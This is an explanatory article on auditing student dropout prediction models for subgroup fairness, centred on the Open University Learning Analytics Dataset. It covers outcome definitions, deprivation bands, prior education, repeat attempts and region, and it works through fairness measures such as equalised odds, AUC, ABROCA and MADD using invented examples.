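# How student dropout prediction models perform across deprivation, prior education, earlier attempts and region

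## How dropout prediction works and what its errors mean for students

A dropout prediction model estimates the probability that a student will withdraw from or fail a course or programme. Universities and colleges run these models inside early warning systems. The systems score current students and give advisers or tutors the names of those who look least likely to finish, so that someone can offer help in time. The Open University, a British distance-learning university that requires no entry qualifications, runs one of the larger systems. It piloted the system on two introductory courses in 2014, and by 2020 tutors on every undergraduate course had access, according to its *OU Analyse Dashboard* page. Whitelock (2024) reported that the system reached 86% of students and more than 500 courses.

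A dropout prediction model can perform well on average but poorly for one kind of student. A university that relies on such a model therefore needs to know whether it works equally well for students from deprived areas, those with little prior education, those repeating a course and those living in different regions, and, if not, whether adjusting the model or its scores can fix the problem. A model may work less well for some groups even when behaviour matters more than background, a finding from which developers sometimes take comfort, because the same pattern of clicks may predict progress well for one group but poorly for another. Shaikhanova, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Predictive Modeling for Educational Equity*, found that activity and early assessments far outweighed demographic facts in their model, but they acknowledged that they had not formally audited it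 for fairness.

### From past records to a list of names

Universities build dropout prediction models from the records of students whose results they already know. For each student, staff combine the final outcome with the facts on record at a chosen moment, such as two weeks into the course. Some of these facts describe background, such as age, earlier qualifications and home area. Others describe study so far, such as marks, failed courses and the number of credits taken. In online teaching, the course website also logs the pages each student opens each day. Apart from the outcome, the data must exclude anything recorded after the chosen moment, because that information will not be available when the model is used to make predictions.

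A fitting procedure then finds the combination of facts that best separates past students who finished from past students who did not. The simplest common method, logistic regression, gives each fact a weight, adds up the weighted facts and squeezes the total into a probability:

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the student and each b is a weight that the procedure fits to the past records. A total of 0 gives a risk score of 0.5, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. *Piloting OU Analyse and the Student Probabilities Model on 12 STEM Modules* describes one of the Open University's two models, which works this way with 70 explanatory variables. Many researchers prefer gradient boosting, which adds together a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by those before it, but the gain can be slight. Shaikhanova and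 colleagues trained both kinds of model on earlier runs of Open University courses and tested them on later runs. Boosting reached an AUC of 0.789, against 0.783 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen non-completer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen completer.

The university then applies the fitted model to students whose results it does not yet know. The timing varies widely between institutions. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani, 2025) describes a model at Massey University in New Zealand, trained on 250,000 past records, that recalculates each student's probability of success every day. The risk score is 1 minus that probability. The Open University's other model runs weekly and predicts only whether a student will submit the next assignment. Tutors see the prediction as a red, amber or green light. The Ontario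 college studied in *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) scores students on entry, before they have done any coursework. The researchers could not inspect the commercial product the college uses, so they built a replica with 46 input variables from the college's records.

To act on risk scores, someone has to set a threshold. Students who score above it are flagged, and staff are told to offer them help. Staff time largely determines where the threshold can be set. In the Ontario replica, the threshold flagged roughly 8–25% of students, depending on the group, which McConvey and colleagues judged to be about what advisers could handle. Shaikhanova and colleagues recommended a threshold of 0.607 for the same reason, since it flags 15% of students at day 14.

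Staff still decide which students get help, so a flagged student may not be contacted and a tutor may still notice one who wasn't flagged. Massey's support team treats the score as one of its main inputs when deciding whom to contact. At the Open University, evaluations of the dashboard's early years found low engagement from tutors, and interviews with 20 staff linked the slow uptake partly to a lack of strong evidence that the predictions helped.

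### The two errors and their costs

A model that uses a threshold to flag students can make two kinds of error. It can miss a student who then withdraws or fails, or it can flag a student who would have finished anyway. The missed-student rate is the share of non-completers the model does not flag, and the detection rate is the share it does flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of completers it flags.

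Shaikhanova and colleagues report that 84% of the students the day-14 model flagged were at risk by their definition, and that these made up 35% of all at-risk students. Out of every 1,000 students, the model flags 150, 126 correctly and 24 wrongly. If those 126 are 35% of all at-risk students, about 360 of the 1,000 were at risk, and the model missed about 234 of them. It therefore missed 65% of at-risk students and wrongly flagged about 4% of those who did well (24 of 640).

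Most of those misses happen because the list is too short. A perfect model with room for only 150 names would still miss 210 of the 360. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them, but it would also produce more false alarms and a longer list than staff can work through. So a university that compares two groups of students is largely measuring how a fixed and inadequate number of places is divided between them.

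The comparison also depends on each group's base rate, the share of its students who withdraw or fail. If half of one group and a fifth of another withdraw or fail, an accurate model will flag a much larger share of the first group, so the unequal flag rates are not a sign of a fault. Base rates do not explain unequal missed-student rates in the same way, because those rates compare only students who did withdraw or fail.

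McConvey and colleagues illustrate how these errors affect students with a composite scene based on earlier fieldwork at the college. At the start of the autumn term, an adviser has forty names on her screen. One is a nineteen-year-old, the first in her family to attend college, whom the model has flagged largely because of her postcode, her funding source and her parents' education. She is managing well. The flag uses up one of the adviser's scarce appointments, and the student takes it as a judgement that she does not belong. The model has not flagged an international student who is struggling with coursework in his third language, because most past international students completed their studies. The adviser first hears of him when he fails to register for the next term. The researchers consider his case more insidious because nobody sees the error while it could still be corrected.

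How much a student loses when a model misses them depends on whether the support works, and there is less evidence on that than the wide use of these systems would suggest. Susnjak and colleagues compared 1,859 Massey students who received support between 2022 and 2024 with unsupported students on the same programmes who had similar records and scores. The supported students failed fewer courses and earned higher grades, but any gain in how fast they moved towards a degree was too uncertain to rely on. This kind of matching can balance only what the university has recorded, so differences in motivation or troubles at home could still explain part of the result. The Open University's evaluators faced the same problem. Students did better where tutors used the dashboard often, but this may be because attentive tutors are more likely to use it. The Massey team also cites a rare randomised trial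 by Herodotou and colleagues (2020), in which a random selection of students with a 31–40% predicted chance of completing received a motivational contact. Significantly more of them stayed on. Students the model misses therefore probably lose something, though how much will vary with the institution and the kind of help.

The harm from a false alarm is harder to determine. A wasted appointment is clearly a harm when appointments are scarce. Stigma is plausible, and Shaikhanova and colleagues worry that students may come to believe the label and disengage, but neither they nor the Ontario researchers measured these harms. The harm presumably depends on what happens after a student is flagged. Massey's outreach ranged from brief text-message nudges to pastoral guidance and referrals, and a text message sent by mistake must hurt less than a mistaken summons.

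### Which student counts as "positive"

Statisticians describe such errors with the words "positive" and "negative", but studies differ on which outcome is positive. From here on, the positive class is students who do not complete, just as a positive medical test means that the disease was found. *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How* (2022) uses the same coding, with 1 for a student who needs intervention. Several other works on fairness in education use the opposite coding. In *Inside the Black Box* (2023), on American college students, a true positive is a student correctly predicted to attain a bachelor's degree. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022) and *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) both treat passing as the positive result, as do McConvey and colleagues, who warn readers about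 this coding.

The same three measures therefore go by different names:

| Measure | If "positive" means does not complete | If "positive" means completes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | True positive rate | True negative rate (1 − false positive rate) |
| Missed-student rate | False negative rate | False positive rate |
| False-alarm rate | False positive rate | False negative rate (1 − true positive rate) |

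Mistaking which outcome counts as positive can reverse a finding. For Canadian students in the Ontario replica, after an adjustment that aligns scores with observed outcomes, McConvey and colleagues report a true positive rate of 0.921 and a false positive rate of 0.438. "Positive" here means success, so the model correctly left alone 92.1% of the students who succeeded, a false-alarm rate of 7.9%, and missed 43.8% of those who did not. A reader who assumed that "positive" meant being in difficulty, as it would in medicine, would wrongly conclude that the model catches 92% of students in difficulty. For international students, the false-alarm rate is 1.9% and the missed-student rate is 56.3%, so the model needlessly flags a smaller share of successful students but misses a larger share of struggling ones. AUC avoids this problem because it stays the same when the two classes are swapped and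 the scores are reversed to match.

### The Open University dataset

Few outsiders can check any of this, because universities seldom publish student records. To publish them, a university has to get permission and remove identities, which is difficult because a few ordinary facts in combination may identify one person. Švábenský, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics*, reviewed five years of papers from three leading conferences and found that only 204 of the 1,076 that analysed data used or supplied an open dataset. Of 35 datasets offered "on request", they obtained 18. They also cite an earlier review of 74 papers on predicting student outcomes, in which only three used public data. All three used the Open University Learning Analytics Dataset (OULAD).

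Kuzilek, Hlosta and Zdrahal (2017) published the dataset, known as OULAD, in *Open University Learning Analytics dataset*, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. OULAD covers seven courses, three in the social sciences and four in science and technology, over 22 "presentations", which are runs of a course with a particular start date in 2013 or 2014. It holds 32,593 registrations, which da Silva, Eicher and Longo (2026), in *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data*, trace to 28,785 different students. Each registration records the student's gender, age band, region, highest earlier qualification, declared disability, number of previous attempts at the course, and a deprivation band for the home area. The dataset also has more than ten million daily summaries of clicks on the course website and about 174,000 assessment results. *Utilizing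 grid search cross-validation with adaptive boosting for augmenting performance* gives the final results as 31% withdrawn, 22% fail, 38% pass and 9% distinction, so the base rate for withdrawing or failing is 53%.

OULAD is popular largely because it combines background, behaviour and outcome in one free file. In *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026), the same da Silva team calls it the field's most-reused testbed. That may overstate its use across learning analytics, since Švábenský and colleagues counted only six uses at the three conferences they reviewed. But few public datasets are comparable for dropout prediction, especially for audits that need deprivation, prior education, earlier attempts and region in the same records.

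Kuzilek and colleagues deliberately chose courses for the dataset that had more than 500 students per presentation and a significant number of failures, so the 53% should not be applied to the whole university or to other universities. The records are also more than a decade old. They compared one course with its 2015 intake and found no significant difference in age, gender, education, region, deprivation or disability, which gives some reassurance about that year but not about later ones. Since then, the Open University's warning system has grown from a pilot into routine practice, so the university now acts on predictions about its students. The dataset also covers only one distance-learning university with open entry. Shaikhanova and colleagues cite work in which models predicted better on fully online courses than on face-to-face or blended ones, so a campus university, which records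 less online activity, should not expect the same accuracy.

Two studies of OULAD may not cover the same students. *ouladFormat R Package* (Howard, 2025) works through one presentation in which only 1,503 of the 1,938 registered students have data of every kind. One of the students with incomplete data had left eight days before teaching began. Analysts who include only students with assessment marks therefore remove many of the earliest leavers, perhaps without noticing.

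Kuzilek and colleagues removed other records to anonymise the data. The software they used widened the age and deprivation bands and deleted records with unusual combinations of gender, age, region, education, deprivation and disability, so that nobody could identify an individual. This cut the file from 38,239 entries to 32,593, a loss of about 15%. The deletions probably removed a larger share of small and unusual groups, so OULAD is likely to be weakest for the students who matter most in an audit of subgroups.

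## Defining the outcome and the student groups

Before computing any subgroup gap, an auditor has to decide who counts as a non-completer and which students belong to each group. The non-completion rate in OULAD ranges from 23% to 53% depending on the definition, and one published audit seems to have swapped the labels for its deprived and privileged students.

### Withdrawal, failure or both

OULAD gives every registration one of four final results: distinction, pass, fail or withdrawn. Kuzilek and colleagues define "withdrawn" as having unregistered from the course. A student who stops working without telling the university presumably gets a fail, so whether a dropout is recorded as withdrawn or failed depends partly on whether they formally unregistered. Each result also applies to only one course. The Open University lets people take a course on its own or as part of a degree, so someone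 who withdraws from one course may still be studying another.

Researchers turn the four results into a yes-or-no outcome in different ways. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), a study of early prediction from click logs, counts a pass or distinction as success and everything else as non-completion. Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025), in *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, also merge withdrawal and failure but use a smaller sample. da Silva and colleagues predict withdrawal alone, so they group students who stay to the end and fail with those who pass. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* describes the opposite choice of removing students who withdrew and predicting failure among the rest.

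| Who counts as a non-completer | Who is in the sample | Non-completers | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrew or failed | All registrations | 17,208 of 32,593 | 53% |
| Withdrew or failed | Students with at least one assessment and one click | 11,039 of 25,690 | 43% |
| Failed | Complete records of students who did not withdraw | 6,907 of 21,562 | 32% |
| Withdrew, counted weekly from week 0 | All registrations | 7,387 of 32,593 | 23% |

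The 7,387 withdrawals in the last row are only some of those in the file. *Utilizing grid search cross-validation with adaptive boosting* puts withdrawals at 31% of registrations, or about 10,100. Students can sign up months ahead, and the weekly records of da Silva and colleagues begin when teaching does, so the other 2,700 or so withdrawals were most likely by students who unregistered before the course started. Whether they count as dropouts is debatable. A model that relies on coursework could not have flagged them, but one that scores students at registration could have.

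Merging the two results can create a subgroup gap, or hide one, when groups differ in how they leave. Take two invented groups of 100 students. In group A, 40 withdraw and 10 fail. In group B, 10 withdraw and 40 fail. Suppose the model catches 80% of students who withdraw and 40% of those who fail, whichever group they are in. (This is plausible, since someone about to leave tends to stop clicking, while someone heading for a failed exam may stay active throughout.)

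| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, withdrawal and failure merged | 50% | 50% |
| Base rate, withdrawal only | 40% | 10% |
| Base rate, failure only, withdrawn students deleted | 17% | 44% |
| Detection rate, merged outcome | 72% | 48% |

When the two outcomes are merged, the detection rates for the two groups differ by 24 points, although the model detects both groups equally well among students who left in the same way. The remedy would be to detect failure better, which would help both groups, whereas adjusting group B's scores would not address the cause of the gap. The group at greater risk also differs between the two outcomes when they are measured separately.

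Opoku and colleagues acknowledge that merging withdrawal and failure into one outcome may mask important distinctions and may introduce or amplify bias. The merged outcome still seems right for deciding whom to flag, because an adviser wants to reach both kinds of student. But an audit should then report the detection rate separately for students who withdrew and students who failed, within each group. Both outcomes also appear in more recent data. *Exploring critical factors of the perceived usefulness of a learning analytics dashboard* describes a 2020 Open University business course with 2,408 students, of whom 34% withdrew and 21% finished without passing. Passing required more than 30% on the last of five assignments as well as 40% overall, so a student with good marks could fail by skipping the last assignment.

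Deleting the students who withdrew can also make a useless model look fair. On the reduced sample, the survey's own logistic regression predicted that every student would pass, so it identified no one who needed help. It still scored perfectly on two fairness measures because its error rates were identical for men and women.

Any outcome an auditor picks reflects what the institution did as well as what the student did. McConvey and colleagues call the recorded outcome in their Ontario data an institutional artifact, and point out that this affects every fairness measure. The college has run support programmes for years but could not supply records of who received help. Some students who would otherwise have failed therefore appear as successes, and if one group received more help than another, its base rate understates the risk its students faced.

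### Students who left before the model could score them

Every student in the sample used by Opoku and colleagues has at least one assessment and at least one click. Comparing their totals with the full OULAD file shows that the sample leaves out 6,903 registrations. Of these, 6,169 (89%) ended in withdrawal or failure, which is 36% of all non-completers in OULAD. Some registrations may be missing because of incomplete background records, but most must belong to students who left early or never really began.

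A university that scores students on day 30 cannot help those who have already left, so it is legitimate to exclude them from a test of the day-30 model. *Early Assessment Submission and Subsequent Course Outcome* (Saputra, 2026) keeps only students who had registered by day 30 and had not unregistered by the end of that day, which leaves 27,350 of the 32,593 registrations. If nearly all of the other 5,243 were withdrawals, then roughly half of all withdrawals in OULAD happen within the first 30 days, and the base rate among the remaining students is about 44%.

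This is close to the 43% in the sample of Opoku and colleagues, but the two rules exclude different students. Saputra's rule uses only what the university knows on day 30. A rule that requires at least one assessment at any time uses information from later in the course. It excludes students who are still enrolled on day 30 but never submit anything, and these are the students an early warning system is meant to find. Excluding them makes the model look better than it would in use, especially for groups with many such students.

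Excluding students who left before the scoring date is legitimate, but it can still affect a comparison between groups. If students from one region tend to leave in the first fortnight and students from another in the third month, a day-30 audit will miss most of the first group's withdrawals but include most of the second's. An auditor can address this by reporting how many students in each group left before the scoring date, alongside the gap between groups among those who stayed.

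Software defaults make such choices easy to overlook. The R package that Howard describes has an option to remove withdrawn students, but it removes only those who left by a week the user sets. The survey's procedure removes all withdrawn students. Two papers could therefore both use the phrase "removed withdrawn students" for quite different exclusions.

### What the deprivation band measures

The Index of Multiple Deprivation (IMD) is an official ranking of small areas. The English version divides the country into neighbourhoods of about 1,500 people and scores each one on seven kinds of deprivation: income, employment, education, health, crime, access to housing and services, and the living environment. Statisticians combine the seven scores, giving most weight to income and employment, and rank the neighbourhoods. Each student has the rank of the neighbourhood containing their postcode.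 OULAD divides the ranking into ten bands of ten percentage points each. The bands were probably narrower before anonymisation, because Kuzilek and colleagues' test comparing OULAD with 2015 data has 19 degrees of freedom, the number that twenty bands would give.

The deprivation band describes the area where a student lives and doesn't directly measure the student's own circumstances. Suppose that 40% of people in the most deprived tenth of areas are poor, compared with 10% of people everywhere else. Out of 1,000 people, 100 live in the most deprived tenth, and 60 of them are not poor. The other 900 include 90 of the 130 poor people, or 69%. Students may also differ from their neighbours, because people who sign up for university courses are not a random sample of the people in their area.

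Misclassification of this kind tends to make gaps look smaller. In the same example, suppose a model misses 60% of poor non-completers and 40% of the others, and that non-completers have the same mix of incomes as their neighbours. The model then misses 48% of non-completers in the deprived areas and 42% elsewhere, so a 20-point gap by income becomes a 6-point gap by area. An audit that finds little difference between IMD bands therefore does not show that the model works equally well for poor and better-off students.

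A measure of the student's own circumstances would be better, but universities often don't have one. *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* (Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri, 2026) uses such a measure for a different dataset, from a British school mathematics platform. It records whether a pupil qualifies for support because the family has little money. The platform has this information for only 29% of its pupils, and they may not represent the rest. Hounzinhin and colleagues also stress that the OULAD band describes the student's home area, not the student's own income. The band is a cruder measure, but it covers nearly everyone.

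Deprivation ranks are also hard to compare across the UK. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each produce their own index, with different ingredients, area sizes and publication dates, and each ranks its areas only against others in the same nation. A neighbourhood in the most deprived tenth of Wales may therefore be better or worse off than one in the most deprived tenth of England, and the ranks don't show which. OULAD includes students from Scotland, Wales and Ireland in the same ten bands, and Kuzilek and colleagues do not explain which index they used for them. The safest approach is to compute deprivation gaps for the English regions first and treat the other nations separately.

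### Which end of the scale is deprived

Kuzilek and colleagues do not say whether the 0–10% band holds the most or the least deprived areas, but it almost certainly holds the most deprived. The English index gives rank 1 to the most deprived neighbourhood, and the other three UK indices rank in the same direction. Researchers who work with UK student records follow the same convention. For example, *How do the post-graduation outcomes of students from gateway courses compare*, a study of medical graduates, codes its first IMD group as "Most deprived".

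The Open University could have reversed the scale when it made the bands, but the outcomes in OULAD make that unlikely. Howard cross-tabulated final result against IMD band for one course and found that students who withdrew or failed came disproportionately from the low bands, as one would expect if low bands mean deprived areas. The pattern is highly significant (chi-squared = 161.74, 27 degrees of freedom) but not strong. For the course's 6,272 registrations, Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, is about 0.09.

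Opoku and colleagues code the bands the other way. They label areas from 0% to 59% "privileged", meaning less deprived, and areas at 60% or above "underprivileged". The mistake is easy to make, because "70–80%" looks like an amount of deprivation but is a position in a ranking that starts with the most deprived areas. If the low bands are the deprived ones, their "privileged" group contains the six most deprived tenths of areas and their "underprivileged" group contains the four least deprived. Their finding that the model had a slightly higher true positive rate for "privileged" students would then apply to students from the more deprived areas.

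Swapping the labels would not fully fix the comparison, because a cut at 60% groups students from the most deprived areas with students from areas slightly better than average. Suppose a model misses 70% of non-completers in the most deprived band and 40% in each of the other nine, a difference of 30 points, and that every band has the same number of non-completers. With a split at 60%, the model misses 45% of non-completers in the deprived group and 40% in the other, a gap most readers would ignore. Splitting at 30%, as Hounzinhin and colleagues do, gives 50% and 40%. Their deprived group, the 30% most deprived areas, holds 33.5% of students, so it is large enough to analyse and still recognisably deprived. Showing all ten bands would be better still, with a two-way split only as a summary.

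### Prior education, earlier attempts and region

Every registration has a value for each of the other three groupings. But neither Kuzilek and colleagues nor the dataset survey tabulates how many students fall into each category, or how many of them withdrew or failed, so an auditor first has to build that table from the raw file.

| Grouping | Values in OULAD | Missing | What the published descriptions report about outcomes |
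|---|---|---|---|
| IMD band | 10 bands | 1,111 (3.4%) | In one course, withdrawal and failure are more common in the low bands |
| Highest prior qualification | 5 levels | 0 | Directly linked to passing or failing, among students who did not withdraw |
| Previous attempts at the course | 0 to 6 | 0 | Failure is more likely after repeated attempts, among students who did not withdraw |
| Region | 13 regions | 0 | No rates reported |

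OULAD has five levels of prior qualification: no formal qualifications, lower than A level (the exams that students in England usually take at 18), A level or equivalent, a higher education qualification, and a postgraduate qualification. These levels don't include grades, whereas the Ontario college's records include high school grades, previous college grades and English scores. Two OULAD students with A levels may have very different preparation, but a model that has only their qualification levels will treat their prior education as the same.

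The number of previous attempts counts only attempts at the same course, so a student who has failed three other courses still has a zero. Opoku and colleagues report a mean of 0.161 and a standard deviation of 0.474 for their sample, which together imply that between about 12% and 15% of the students had tried the course before. No more than about 1.5% can have had three or more earlier attempts. With so few of these students, there is little choice but to compare first-time students with everyone else, as the survey does, even though a student on a second attempt probably has little in common with one on a sixth.

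Routine data cleaning can shrink this group further. Hounzinhin and colleagues keep only each student's first registration, which avoids counting anyone twice but discards the later registrations that matter for an audit of repeat students. The main function in Howard's package goes further and removes repeat students whenever the user combines all the runs of a course.

The Open University sometimes transfers a repeat student's assessment result from an earlier run of the course, and OULAD marks such a result as "banked". A model that counts submitted assignments may treat a banked result as evidence that the student is working now, even if they have not yet done anything. It may also raise the student's risk score because they have few clicks, although they don't need to redo the work. Both errors affect only repeat students, so they can produce a subgroup gap that has nothing to do with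 how predictable those students are. Saputra excludes banked results when deciding who has submitted an assignment by day 30. Anyone comparing repeat students with first-time students should do the same or give the model the banked flag as a separate input.

Region has 13 values with no natural order. *Context-Aware Testing* (2024), a paper on using language models to suggest weak spots in other models, lists them as ten English regions, such as London, East Anglian and North Western, plus Scotland, Wales and Ireland. Any two-way split, such as London against the rest, averages over places that may differ in opposite directions. Comparing each region with all the others avoids this but requires thirteen comparisons, several of which will look striking by chance. Region also overlaps with deprivation, because a Scottish student's deprivation band may come from a different index from an English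 student's. A gap between Scotland and England within the same band could therefore reflect differences between the indices as much as differences between the students.

### Missing bands and tiny categories

The 1,111 registrations without an IMD band are only 3.4% of the file, and most analysts delete them. Saputra's count for one course run suggests they should not. Of 1,983 students enrolled at day 30, 133 had no recorded band, and 67% of those students passed, against 50% of the rest. Deleting them removes a group that did unusually well, and if they cluster in one region, that region's base rate will look worse than it is. Keeping "band unknown" as its own category avoids this and lets the auditor check whether the model works for these students too.

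Anonymisation affects small categories most. Kuzilek and colleagues set the software so that every student would share the same six background facts with at least four others. Those facts allow 7,800 combinations, not counting unknown bands, so the 32,593 registrations would average about four per combination, below the minimum of five. Common combinations easily meet that minimum, but a student over 55 with no formal qualifications in a thinly populated region is likely to be missing from the file. The students with no formal qualifications who remain in OULAD therefore probably have more typical backgrounds.

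Further cleaning can remove more students. Saputra drops students in any category where everyone, or no one, had submitted an assignment by the chosen day, since such a category allows no comparison. This removed 30 students at day 30, but at day 14 it removed 1,465 and left 450. The rule is reasonable for Saputra's question about submission, but a similar rule in a fairness audit would remove the small groups the audit is meant to protect.

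It is usually better to report students with no formal qualifications both as a separate group and merged with the next level up, lower than A level. Any firm conclusion should come from the merged group, which gives steadier numbers but hides the students for whom open entry matters most. The separate group is small, so its results should appear with its count and margin of error, which will often be too wide to support a conclusion.

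## Choosing measures of a subgroup gap

After defining the outcome and the groups, an auditor still has to choose which measures to compare, and that choice can determine whether the audit finds a gap. A model can rank students equally well within two groups, and give each group scores that match its outcomes, while flagging everyone in one group and nobody in the other.

In an invented example, one group of 1,000 students comes from less deprived areas and another group of 1,000 comes from more deprived areas. The model gives every student a risk score of either 0.2 or 0.7.

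| Group | Outcome | Score 0.2 | Score 0.7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less deprived | Complete | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Less deprived | Do not complete | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| More deprived | Complete | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| More deprived | Do not complete | 40 | 560 | 600 |

The scores are exactly right for both groups. In each, 20% of students with a score of 0.2 and 70% of those with a score of 0.7 do not complete. The groups differ only in the share of students with each score, which gives them base rates of 40% and 60%. Any gap in a measure here therefore comes from that difference.

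### Errors at one threshold

If the university flags every student with a score above 0.5, it flags 400 less deprived students and 800 more deprived ones. The detection rate is 70% in the less deprived group (280 of 400 non-completers) and 93.3% in the more deprived group (560 of 600). The false-alarm rates are 20% (120 of 600 completers) and 60% (240 of 400). In the more deprived group, the university therefore flags a larger share of both the students who need help and those who would have completed anyway.

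Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, turned comparisons of this kind into two formal standards. Equalised odds requires both rates to match:

P(flagged | group A, outcome y) = P(flagged | group B, outcome y), for completers and for non-completers

Equal opportunity requires a match between groups for only one of the two outcomes, called the "advantaged" outcome. In lending, for example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting it whichever group they belong to.

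Dropout prediction does not fit this neatly, because non-completion is not an advantaged outcome. The benefit on offer is help, however, and the students with the best claim to it are those who would otherwise not complete. Equal opportunity then means equal detection rates among non-completers, and the gap in the example is 23.3 points. A study that codes completion as the positive class, as several in education do, and applies the formula mechanically will instead compare the share of completers whom the model correctly does not flag. That share is 80% in one group and 40% in the other, a gap of 40 points. Studies could report either figure as the "equal opportunity difference".

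Some researchers prefer one number that covers both kinds of error. The average odds difference is the mean of the two gaps:

average odds difference = ½ [(detection rate B − detection rate A) + (false-alarm rate B − false-alarm rate A)]

With the more deprived group as B, the average odds difference is ½ (0.233 + 0.400) = 0.317. Reversing the coding of the outcome conveniently changes only its sign, but the measure has a serious flaw because it can be zero even when a model is worse for one group in both respects. This would happen if the model's detection rate were 20 points lower for deprived students and its false-alarm rate 20 points higher. Averaging the absolute gaps removes the problem, but reporting the two gaps separately is better still because missing a student and flagging one needlessly have different consequences.

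Every measure in this family describes the model at one threshold. If the university lowered its threshold to 0.1, the model would flag everyone, all four rates would be 100%, and both gaps would be zero. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, object to equalised odds partly because people who evaluate a model often do not know which threshold others will use. This objection matters for a researcher publishing a general-purpose model, but much less for a university that already runs a warning system and knows its threshold.

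### The share flagged

The simplest measure compares the share of each group that the model flags, without using the students' outcomes. The standard that the two shares should be equal is called demographic parity or statistical parity. In the example the shares are 40% and 80%, a difference of 40 percentage points. Some researchers use the ratio, here 0.5. Riazy, Simbeck and Schreck (2020), in *Fairness in Learning Analytics*, trace the usual cut-off for the ratio, 0.8, to American guidelines on discrimination in hiring and promotion.

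The cut-off does not transfer well to dropout prediction, because even an accurate model flags unequal shares of groups whose base rates differ. With base rates of 40% and 60%, a perfect model would have a ratio of 0.67 and fail. Hardt and colleagues make the same objection to demographic parity in general, and add that a model can satisfy it by selecting accurately in one group and poorly in the other, as long as the percentages match. Gardner and colleagues point out that a model held to demographic parity could not show a real difference in dropout, which staff need to know about to offer support.

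The share flagged is still worth recording because it indicates how many appointments each group will need and how many of its students will be labelled at risk. An auditor can also compute it in the second week of term, whereas the other measures, except MADD (below), require outcomes that won't be known for months.

### Ranking: AUC and ABROCA

AUC does not depend on a threshold. An auditor computes it within each group, counting a pair of students with equal scores as half:

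AUC = P(non-completer's score > completer's score) + ½ P(scores equal)

In the less deprived group, the non-completer has the higher score in 56% of pairs (0.7 × 0.8) and ties in 38%, which gives an AUC of 0.75. In the more deprived group, these figures are 37.3% and 58.7%, and the AUC is 0.667. The gap in AUC is 0.083.

A group's AUC depends only on the order of the scores within that group. Suppose a third group were identical to the less deprived students, except that the model gave them scores of 0.1 and 0.4 where it should give 0.2 and 0.7. Their AUC would also be 0.75, because the order would not change. At a threshold of 0.5, though, the model would flag none of them, and its detection rate would fall from 70% to zero.

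A second weakness shows up when a model is better for one group at strict thresholds and better for the other at loose ones. To see this, an auditor can draw a ROC curve for each group, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from high to low. AUC is the area under the curve. If two curves cross, one group's advantage on the left can cancel the other's on the right, and the AUCs may be equal although the curves are far apart. Gardner and colleagues proposed ABROCA to prevent the cancelling. It adds up the distance between the curves whichever one is on top:

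ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(x) − ROC_B(x)| dx

Here x is a false-alarm rate and ROC(x) is the detection rate the group reaches at that false-alarm rate.

In the example, each curve consists of two straight lines. The less deprived curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.2, 0.7) to (1, 1), and the more deprived curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.6, 0.933) to (1, 1). Points along the lines correspond to drawing lots among students with the same score. The curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 0.53. The area between them is 0.103 to the left of the crossing, where the less deprived curve is higher, and 0.020 to the right, where the more deprived curve is higher. ABROCA is the sum of these areas, 0.123, and the AUC gap is their difference, 0.083.

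Gardner and colleagues tested five kinds of dropout model on 44 massive open online courses, comparing performance for men and women. The ROC curves for the two groups often crossed. In one business course, a neural network's curves crossed at four points, with an ABROCA of 0.043. The models' average ABROCA across all the courses ranged from 0.018 to 0.035. The paper's statement that the practical range of ABROCA is 0.5 to 1 must be a slip, since two curves that both beat chance can enclose an area of at most 0.5. The model with the lowest average ABROCA was also the worst predictor, with an AUC of 0.558. ABROCA means little without the AUCs, because a model that guesses at random is equally useless for everyone and has an ABROCA of zero apart from chance variation.

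ABROCA compares the groups at equal false-alarm rates, not equal thresholds, and two groups usually reach the same false-alarm rate at different thresholds. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the detection rate in the example is 70% for the less deprived group and 31% for the more deprived group. At the shared threshold of 0.5, the more deprived group has the higher detection rate, 93.3% against 70%. In the extreme case, which Hardt and colleagues call matching ROC curves, two groups share one curve but sit at different points on it for any given threshold. The imaginary third group and the less deprived group are an example, with an ABROCA of exactly zero even though the model flags 40% of one group and nobody in the other.

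Published ABROCA values also need checking, because papers don't all use the same formula. Riazy and colleagues, who studied OULAD, define ABROCA as one group's AUC minus the other's. In the example, this would give 0.083, while Gardner's formula gives 0.123. If the two groups' curves cross evenly, their version could give zero even when Gardner's ABROCA is large. Random variation also makes the two versions differ, because it can only increase Gardner's ABROCA, as Borchers and Baker (2025) point out in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*.

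### Comparing the scores themselves

MADD, short for Model Absolute Density Distance, compares the two groups' score distributions without using outcomes or thresholds. Verger, Lallé and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Model "MADD"?*, round every score to the nearest step, usually 0.01, find the share of each group at each step, and add up the absolute differences:

MADD = Σₖ |share of group A with score k − share of group B with score k|

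MADD runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 2, when the groups have no score in common. In the example it is |0.6 − 0.2| + |0.4 − 0.8| = 0.8. Half of MADD, here 40%, is the share of either group whose scores would have to change for the distributions to match. No threshold could produce a larger difference between the groups in the share flagged.

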